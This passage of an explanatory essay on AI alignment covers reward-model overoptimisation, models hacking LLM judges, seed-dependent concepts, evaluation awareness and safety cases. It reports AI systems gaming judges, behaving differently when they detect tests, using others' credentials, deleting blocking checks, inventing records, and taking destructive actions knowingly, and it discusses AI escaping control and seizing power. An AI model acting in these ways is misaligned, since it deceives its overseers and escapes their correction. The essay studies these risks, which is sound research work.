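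With 10,000 plans, the winner scores about 5.4 on average. Value and error have the same spread, so each accounts for half of a high score on average, and the winner's true value is about 2.7. The score far overstates the winner's value, but the winner is still a good choice, since a random plan is worth 0 on average and the plan with the highest true value is worth about 3.9. Further search still helps, since with a million plans the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

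The outcome is very different if the error has much heavier tails than the value, meaning huge errors are far more common than in a bell curve. Suppose one plan in a thousand gets an extra error between 0 and 1,000, and nothing else changes.

| Plans searched | Winner's true value with ordinary errors | Winner's true value with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
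| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0 |

A set of ten plans almost never includes one with a huge scoring error, so the two scores work equally well. Among ten thousand plans, about ten have huge errors, and the one with the largest error gets the top score almost regardless of its value, so on average it is worth no more than a plan picked at random. Yet someone who checked the faulty score on 300 random plans would probably find nothing wrong with it.

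The example assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values. In practice, a plan that scores high by deceiving the evaluator could be much worse than a random one.

### The dispute over faces

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is "fragile". He thought that if a description of everything people value left out only their dislike of boredom, the best future by that description might repeat one perfect moment forever. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face with no nose hardly looks like a face. But image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace showed eight generated faces that she hadn't specially selected, though she said she had once seen one made of neon green goo.

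Grace wrote that a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong. She could not think of a disastrous set of values that was close enough to ours to result from such training, and she doubted that an AI with a slightly different concept of justice would be disastrous.

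Nate Soares answered that he would take notice when the *most* face-like image possible looked human. Critics thought this misdescribed generators, which draw samples from the range of images that resemble their training photographs rather than search for the most face-like one. When one critic set a generator's random inputs to their most likely values, it produced an ordinary-looking face.

Soares's defenders replied that the most typical face is not the one with the highest score. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one, which for a language model may be a single word. The score must therefore still be accurate in extreme cases. The equivalent test for faces would search for the image that a recogniser rates as most face-like. Early attempts to make pictures this way gave nightmarish results.

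The best-known evidence of what a search can do to a recogniser comes from adversarial examples, pictures changed very slightly to make it give a wrong answer. Some arithmetic shows why searching for such changes is so much more effective than making random ones. Suppose the recogniser's score is a simple sum over the 65,536 pixels of a small picture, and a barely visible change to one pixel moves the score up or down by one unit. Changing every pixel at random typically moves the score by about 256 units, because most of the effects cancel out. Choosing every change to raise the score moves it by 65,536 units. Real networks are more complicated, but they too can cope well with grainy photographs and still fail on small changes chosen to mislead them.

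Grace's evidence shows that a network can learn a complicated concept without leaving out anything important, and Soares's question doesn't count against that. But she also used faces to argue that an AI could *carry out* our values, and there the comparison is weaker. People can tell almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, but they can't tell so easily whether a plan would turn out well. A terrible plan could also do far more harm than a monstrous face, so an error rate of one in a million, which is excellent for a face generator, could be too high for an AI that makes plans.

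Some critics thought an AI could plan the way image generators work, by proposing familiar kinds of plans and using a score only to choose among them. One of Soares's defenders objected that this gives up quality to get typical results. That matters little for faces, but he thought most good futures would look strange to us now. A critic answered that the AI could keep learning from its own plans, and that people can plan things nobody has done before.

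Another participant suggested that an image designed to excite the face-detecting parts of a human brain as much as possible would probably look bizarre too. If so, our own concept of a face might not hold up under a hard enough search, so failing that test wouldn't show that a concept is alien.

### Good answers and good targets

Soares had the same objection to Barnett's proposal to ask GPT-4 which outcomes are good. He argued that a model can answer ethical dilemmas well without identifying anything safe to optimise for. He did not think a better ethicist would solve this. In his view, people's answers to dilemmas contain only a small part of what they would use to work out which futures are worth having. He also recalled Yudkowsky saying years earlier that the difficulty lay in cases beyond those people can easily approve or reject, though he hadn't looked up the passages.

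Barnett thought this underrated GPT-4, which can discuss moral subtleties far beyond simple dilemmas. He replied that if ordinary people can identify concepts that are safe to optimise for, GPT-4 nearly can too, and he expected its successors to fix most of the remaining faults. Soares answered that ordinary people can't do it either, at least not directly or in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimiser. Barnett asked whether he meant that nobody could do it or that only exceptional people could. He thought it would be a little silly to deny that ordinary people could do it together, given time to deliberate. Soares accepted that sufficiently careful people could do it if indirect methods were allowed.

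Soares's answer separates this problem from the one in the 2008 counting argument. If an ordinary person's judgment would also fail as the target of a search, then a machine with exactly the same concept of "good" would fail too, so showing that a model's concepts are like ours can't establish that they would hold up. Barnett's reply has the same limitation, because it compares the model with people on questions somebody chose, which reveals little about the mistakes a search would find in either.

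### Optimising against a learned score

Developers have run into a version of this problem when they train a model to score well on a reward model, which is itself trained to score outputs. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a model optimises heavily for a reward model's score. They used a fixed model in place of human raters, trained reward models on its preferences, and then optimised for those reward models' scores.

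According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), as the optimised model moved away from its starting point, its score from the fixed model first rose, roughly as the square root of the distance, and then stalled or fell. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces the 2022 study's main graph, which plots the gap between the two scores for reward models of several sizes. Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this only slows the problem, and each round of retraining helps less than the one before.

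Aouad and colleagues found that training of this kind behaves much like the selection example. In their mathematical model, a system chooses among options whose true values follow a bell curve, guided only by noisy comparisons between pairs of them. The best gain it can achieve grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the system may move from its starting point. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit, so a developer who lets the system search harder without collecting more comparisons eventually gains nothing and risks doing harm. More data helps only slowly. When the data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by about 41%.

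They tested the formula on reward models of up to 4 billion weights, with a 70-billion-weight model standing in for human raters. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, which is good evidence that bell-curve errors describe moderate search fairly well. But the answers all came from an ordinary language model, so the experiment was very unlikely to turn up options that nobody has seen before. Aouad and colleagues also cite a mathematical model by Marklund and colleagues (2026), in which catastrophe is likely when an agent pursues outcomes across a very large space of possibilities.

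### Language models as judges

A reward model usually outputs only a number. A language model used as a judge can draw on everything it learned in pretraining, and it resembles the kind of judge Barnett had in mind.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them according to how likely a judge rated their answers to be right. The judge saw each problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. Across the twelve pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any pairing. Yet the judges accepted a growing share of answers in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded the acceptance rate.

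The table gives results for the smaller model, which could solve 33% of the new problems at the start. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge (billions of weights) | Wrong answers accepted at first | Wrong answers accepted late in training | New problems solved after 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (1) | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo (7) | 27% | 89% | 21% |
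| Llama (3) | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama (8) | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen (1.5) | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen (3) | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen (7) | 16% | 47% | 33% |

With the weakest judge, the model almost stopped solving problems, while the judge came to accept nearly everything the model wrote. The accepted answers tended to be fluent. For example, the largest Qwen judge accepted an answer in which the larger of the two models correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

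Wang also rewarded the models for answers that really were correct. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges had caused its failure to improve. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with this reward, but its accuracy stayed close to where it began, so the weak judges had caused its collapse.

Within each family, the larger judge held up better. But judges of similar size from different families varied widely, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge ended up accepting more wrong answers than a Qwen judge less than half its size. Better pretraining might explain this, but the families also differ in other ways, and the study didn't isolate the cause. Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training generally held up better later, though twelve pairings are too few for a precise estimate.

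Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a less reassuring pattern in creative writing. They compared judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but training writers with the quick judges led to better writing in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one comparison, the writer trained with a reasoning judge reached a quality rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the writer trained with a quick judge reached 961. A reasoning judge could also become more accurate on the fixed stories while getting worse at training writers.

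This comes close to showing directly that a judge can be accurate on typical cases but unreliable as a target for optimization. However, the two kinds of judge also differed in how they had learned to judge. The quality ratings came from a larger model, which agreed with Reddit readers' votes on 79% of human-written stories but may have been less reliable on the trained writers' stories. A smaller follow-up that used a different model as the rater was inconclusive.

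Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. With Wang's results, this is fair evidence that larger judges hold up longer, but no judge in either study had more than 14 billion weights. Neither study shows that any judge would hold up indefinitely. Even Wang's best judge went from accepting about one in six wrong answers to accepting nearly half of them.

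### Carlsmith's case for concepts that are good enough

In an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Joe Carlsmith accepts much of their worry. He thinks that AI systems built with current methods may well have somewhat alien motives. He also grants that if a system's long-term goals are even slightly wrong and it pursues them with extreme force, the resulting world would be roughly worthless to us. (A formal result points the same way. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that if raising one score can never lower another, the two must rank all possible ways of behaving identically, trivial cases aside.)

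But Carlsmith denies that people need to build such a system. He would rather have AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. These systems apply their concepts to their own actions and don't use them to rank every possible future. In his example, a system that tried to minimise the number of lies would tell one now to prevent five later. A system that refuses to lie only checks whether its next statement would be a lie, and won't tell one even to prevent five. It doesn't search for the most honest possible world, so a slightly odd concept of lying does less damage.

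He compares this with image recognisers. They can be misled by adversarial examples that wouldn't mislead a person, but they are reliable enough for real use, including on many pictures unlike those they were trained on. Similarly, a somewhat alien concept of obedience would be good enough if it led to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the system met. People can also reduce the number of such situations by limiting what the system can do.

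The comparison is fair as long as nothing is searching for the recogniser's mistakes, but Carlsmith acknowledges that something might be. People will want some AI systems to pursue ambitious goals over years, and refusing to break rules then gets in the way of those goals. A system that won't lie, for example, may find a way to take power without lying.

Suppose a system's concept of a forbidden action misses one harmful plan in 10,000. If the system considers just one harmful plan, it will almost certainly reject it. But if it keeps considering harmful plans until one seems permissible, and the misses are independent, it has about a 63% chance of accepting one within 10,000 attempts. So the same concept could be good enough for an assistant that rarely considers harmful plans but not for a system that searches hard for a way around its rules.

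Carlsmith also acknowledges that his argument gives no extra comfort about systems that only pretend to share our aims, and that alien motives make it harder for people to predict what a system will do in new situations. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with research into safer ones. If AI systems are smarter than people and have strange motives, he thinks relying on them to turn down chances to take power is "extremely dangerous". He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this might work, but he wants people to move quickly to a situation where they don't have to depend on it.

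### When systems search this hard

The problem arises when a system compares a great many options by a learned score and some of those scores are badly wrong. A model that only imitates human writing hardly makes such comparisons. It has no particular tendency to favor outputs it has misjudged, so its mistakes should be about as common in use as in a fair test. If asked for a kind letter, it writes a typical one rather than searching for the text that would score highest for kindness.

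However, developers add search in several ways. They may generate hundreds of answers and keep the one a judge scores highest, or let an agent retry a task until its work passes a checker. Training by reward is also a search, since over thousands of attempts it strengthens whatever scored well. By the end of training, each of Wang's models could produce an answer that the judge would accept on the first try, without having to plan how, because the search had already happened.

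The first rows of the selection table suggest that limiting the search helps. Many developers keep a model close to its original behaviour during training, and Aouad and colleagues recommend letting it move further from that behaviour only as the number of human comparisons grows. But this also keeps the model close to what it could already do. Someone who wants a cure no researcher has thought of has a reason to allow more search, and will then depend more on scores for options nobody has tested.

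How soon people can discover a mistake also matters. In mathematics, they can look up the right answer, stop the training and replace the judge. When the judge scores a plan whose effects take ten years to appear, they may not find out in time. Suppose a company uses one model both to draft its letters and to rank 10,000 business plans written by another system. The model would have the same concept of a good outcome in both jobs, but ranking the plans would be far more likely to run into a rare, large mistake in that concept, and the company might act on the chosen plan before discovering the mistake.

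## Can tests before deployment now show how a model will extend a concept?

Developers want to find a rare, large mistake in a model's concepts before anyone acts on it. The 2008 argument implies that they can't count on testing to find it, because good behaviour from a weak AI does not show that it has the right concept. Yudkowsky called this problem "unpatchable", meaning that it had no quick fix. He thought there were deep ways to address it but left them out of the post.

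Certification can rest on less than proof, however. In some industries where failures can kill people, engineers write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Test results can support such an argument without guaranteeing that the system is safe. How much they support it depends on what a system that passes is likely to have learned.

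### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose two learners take the same test. Before the test, each may have learned the intended concept, a rival that the test would expose, or a rival that would pass the test and go wrong later. The probabilities given for these three cases are invented.

| | Learner with scattered biases | Learner with human-like biases |
|---|---|---|
| Intended concept | 1% | 60% |
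| Rival that the test exposes | 90% | 37% |
| Rival that passes and goes wrong later | 9% | 3% |
| Chance of the intended concept after a pass | 10% | 95% |

A pass is far more reassuring for the second learner. But in both cases the test rules out only the rivals it can expose, so the odds of the intended concept against the hidden rivals stay at 1 to 9 for the first learner and 20 to 1 for the second. More questions of the same kind would not change these odds.

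A human-like inductive bias makes tests much more informative, which is why we can learn a lot about a student from a short exam. But a pass alone doesn't show whether the learner has that bias. Language models' agreement with people on familiar cases suggests that their bias is more human-like than Yudkowsky expected, but nobody knows how likely they are to have learned a different concept that fits the same cases.

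Researchers can get some idea of how a model will extend a concept by training it several times and changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If two copies pass the same test but disagree about another case, at least one of them is wrong about that case. Agreement is less informative, because every copy may have learned the same wrong concept.

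### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used this method on image recognisers, medical systems and language models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data. These models may still behave very differently on data from other sources.

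They distinguish this from faults that come from the training data itself. They cite a skin-cancer recogniser that relied on ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried real information about the doctors' judgment, so any model trained to get the best possible score would use it, and retraining would probably produce the same fault. When a procedure is underspecified, a sound model could score as well as a faulty one, and whether the developers get a sound one depends partly on chance.

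Their language example used BERT-large, which has 340 million weights. They pretrained five copies on the same text and fine-tuned each 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test.

The researchers then tried sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, one of them described by profession. The pronoun's gender affected the models' answers even though the rest of the sentence was enough to settle them, and the effect tended to follow the share of women who work in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models, and a model's score on the ordinary test barely predicted where it fell in that range. Models from the same pretraining run tended to be alike, so part of the difference arose before fine-tuning. Every model used the stereotype to some extent, which suggests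 a shared bias whose strength varied by chance.

The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image recogniser, 50 times. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model pretrained on far more pictures, 30 times. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation among copies in brackets, in percentage points.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
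| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The larger model, BiT, was more accurate on all three sets. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures but more on pictures with altered contrast. On a separate collection of photographs gathered differently, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed 51% of the time, and two copies of BiT disagreed 25% of the time. Scale and pretraining seem to have reduced this disagreement, but the comparison favors BiT because all its copies started from the same pretrained network.

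The same thing happened in a system meant for clinics. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease differed more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test.

### Do larger language models vary less?

Tests before deployment can probably show how a model will extend a concept to common cases. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of language models, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Apart from a few outlying runs, training went much the same way whatever the random seed.

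In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities from five training runs of each model size. The runs' predictions grew less alike when the models began to use context, even though each model was getting better at prediction. Later, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, while the smallest models' hardly did.

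On rare words, the trained copies disagreed more than they had before training. (Untrained networks start out agreeing because they give almost every word the same probability.) Rare words in ordinary text are a much milder test than a new kind of moral case. Still, high average agreement can hide disagreement about unusual cases.

Whether a model acquires an ability can also depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that on some tasks, models differing only in their random seed can split into two groups, one performing much better than the other.

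The study closest to Yudkowsky's concern is about refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 models, each with a billion weights, the same safety training. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of a set of requests worded to get round that training. Two models from the same pretraining run had almost the same pattern of failures, with a correlation of 0.984. For two models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, the correlation fell to 0.811. Using different data as well lowered it only to 0.779.

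So models with the same data and the same safety training shared most of the boundary, but part of it was left to chance. The requests that most often got past one model got past a model from another run on the same data only about 7% less often. Developers can therefore learn a good deal about one model by testing another trained the same way, but they can't assume that the two will fail on the same requests.

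Variation between training runs can affect some behaviors much more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a larger model, with 35 billion weights, that researchers fine-tuned three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. Accuracy varied more between these runs than under any change of data or method they tried, which overturned five conclusions they had already written down. All three versions reasoned in Greek every time and at similar length, so a test that checked only the language would not have distinguished them. But the share of answers that never gave the result in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%.

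Nobody seems to have published a comparison of this kind for a frontier model, which would be extremely expensive to pretrain several times.

### Models that notice the test

A test may also fail because the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can change a model's behaviour even on familiar cases. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied the problem together in 2025. In a later post from the two organisations, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

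Developers now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always mention it in its written reasoning. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, from the same month, Anthropic reported that the model remarked significantly more often than its predecessors that it was being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported similar findings about two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

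By November the figures were higher. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators had used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge had scored their findings. In 43% of the transcripts, the activity seemed to connect an awareness of being tested with something the model chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema reasonably complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

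One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

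Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 23% of real ones.

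The results seem to depend on what the models thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed they were meant to heed the warnings succeeded 61% of the time. Those that thought they were meant to resist malicious instructions planted in the material succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly. But if awareness of being tested can either raise or lower success rates, subtracting a fixed amount won't correct for it.

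Yudkowsky's worry in 2008 was different, because it applies even if the AI doesn't know it is being tested. Even if developers could build a test that no model recognised, they would learn directly only how the model behaves in the situations they had included, not in those they had left out.

The two problems make each other worse, though. Only a system that can tell a test from real use could follow the rule "heed warnings when this looks like a test," so gaining that ability adds one more rival rule that passes the tests.

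### Learning from real use

The argument for optimism builds on the philosopher Colin Allen's point that real engineers test and refine earlier designs instead of going straight to an all-powerful machine. Each release of a model exposes it to cases that the testers had not thought of.

This approach suits mistakes that are rare but not catastrophic. Suppose a model misapplies a concept once in a million uses. A test with 3,000 cases has about a 0.3% chance of including such a mistake, even if the cases are a fair sample of real use. In 100 million real uses, the model will make about 100 such mistakes, and if people notice a few, they can look for the cause.

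In July 2026, OpenAI reported that after incidents with a model built for long tasks, it paused the model's use inside the company and turned the failures into new tests. It said that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that the corrections carried over to situations beyond those incidents, which patching each known failure would not have achieved.

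Developers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. In the audits, AI agents use a large amount of computing power to look for faults. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked them and inventing records without telling the user. Such a search can find a hidden rival concept that random questions would miss, but it can't show how often the fault will matter in practice.

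In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its models' cybersecurity evaluations. Developers should revise their estimates in response to new evidence, but this revision also means that the earlier tests had left Anthropic more confident than it later thought justified.

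Outsiders have begun to check the tests. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which Transluce staff would work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

OpenAI acknowledges a limit to correcting models between versions. According to a Japanese summary on HeadTopics of its December post, the company warned that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for trusting a more capable one. It gave the example of a test environment that seems realistic to one generation but may look artificial to the next. The warning would hold even if no model ever recognised a test, because a more capable model can do things that nobody had reason to test in its predecessor.

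### Looking inside the network

Two concepts can give the same answer to every test question and still work differently inside the network. In the smile example, a network with the narrower concept would have to take into account whether the object was alive, which a network that had learned "has an upturned mouth" could ignore. If researchers found that a network's classification didn't depend on any internal representation of whether the object was alive, they would have reason to worry before anyone showed it a molecular smiley-face. Shane Legg suggested something like this in 2008 when he proposed looking for a machine's ethical concepts in its "brain".

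Tests before deployment can now show a little about how a model will extend a concept. When Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, Anthropic found internal signs that it was aware of breaking the rules. Behaviour alone would not have shown whether the model had misunderstood the rules or knowingly broken them. Clearer examples might help correct a misunderstanding, but they would probably not stop a model from knowingly breaking the rules.

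Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and observe how it then behaves. A participant in an online thread started by Ivanov quoted an Anthropic system card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.6, that described such an experiment. The researchers suppressed a pattern of activity that distinguished tests from ordinary conversation. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved moderately more, though still less than the unaltered Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other patterns, including random ones chosen for comparison, had much smaller effects. So part of the model's good behaviour in tests seemed to depend on recognising them, but much of it did not.

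Inspecting a network's activity gives better evidence than a test score, because it rules out some explanations that the score leaves open. But the evidence still underdetermines what a pattern in that activity represents. Researchers usually identify a pattern by comparing the network's activity on two sets of examples, such as tests and conversations. The pattern might represent "this is a test", or something else that differs between the sets, such as an artificial style of writing. Researchers can check their label on further examples, but only on ones that somebody has thought of. An inspection also applies to only one version of a network, so developers have to repeat it when they train the next.

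### Power that cannot be taken back

In Yudkowsky's scenario, people can switch the AI off, retrain it or refuse to cooperate while it is weak, but not once it is powerful. No series of releases can test this change in advance, because observing how a system behaves with power that nobody can take back requires giving it that power. If it then behaved badly, people couldn't correct it in a later version.

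Developers could instead simulate the situation by making a system believe that it had escaped all control. But a system capable of taking such power might well detect that the opportunity was fake, for the same reasons that current models detect artificial tests, and more extraordinary situations are harder to simulate convincingly. If the system behaved well, the developers would not know whether it would do the same with real power or had merely recognised the simulation.

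Smaller opportunities can still provide evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had access to real computers, and investigators learned from what the agents did. Developers can give a system a little more authority at each stage and take it back if something goes wrong. Good behaviour through many such increases is some reason to expect good behaviour after the next one, much as draws from one barrel can be evidence about a similar barrel.

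The evidence is stronger the more the next stage resembles those already tested. Access to a second company server may be much like access to the first, but control over the people or machines that could shut the system down removes the consequences that may have kept the system's behaviour acceptable until then.

Tests before deployment are still useful, but what a safety case can claim from them depends on the context in which the system will be used. Good test results, a record of real use and some inspection of the network could together make a strong argument for deploying a system that people can still stop, but a much weaker one if they could not stop it.
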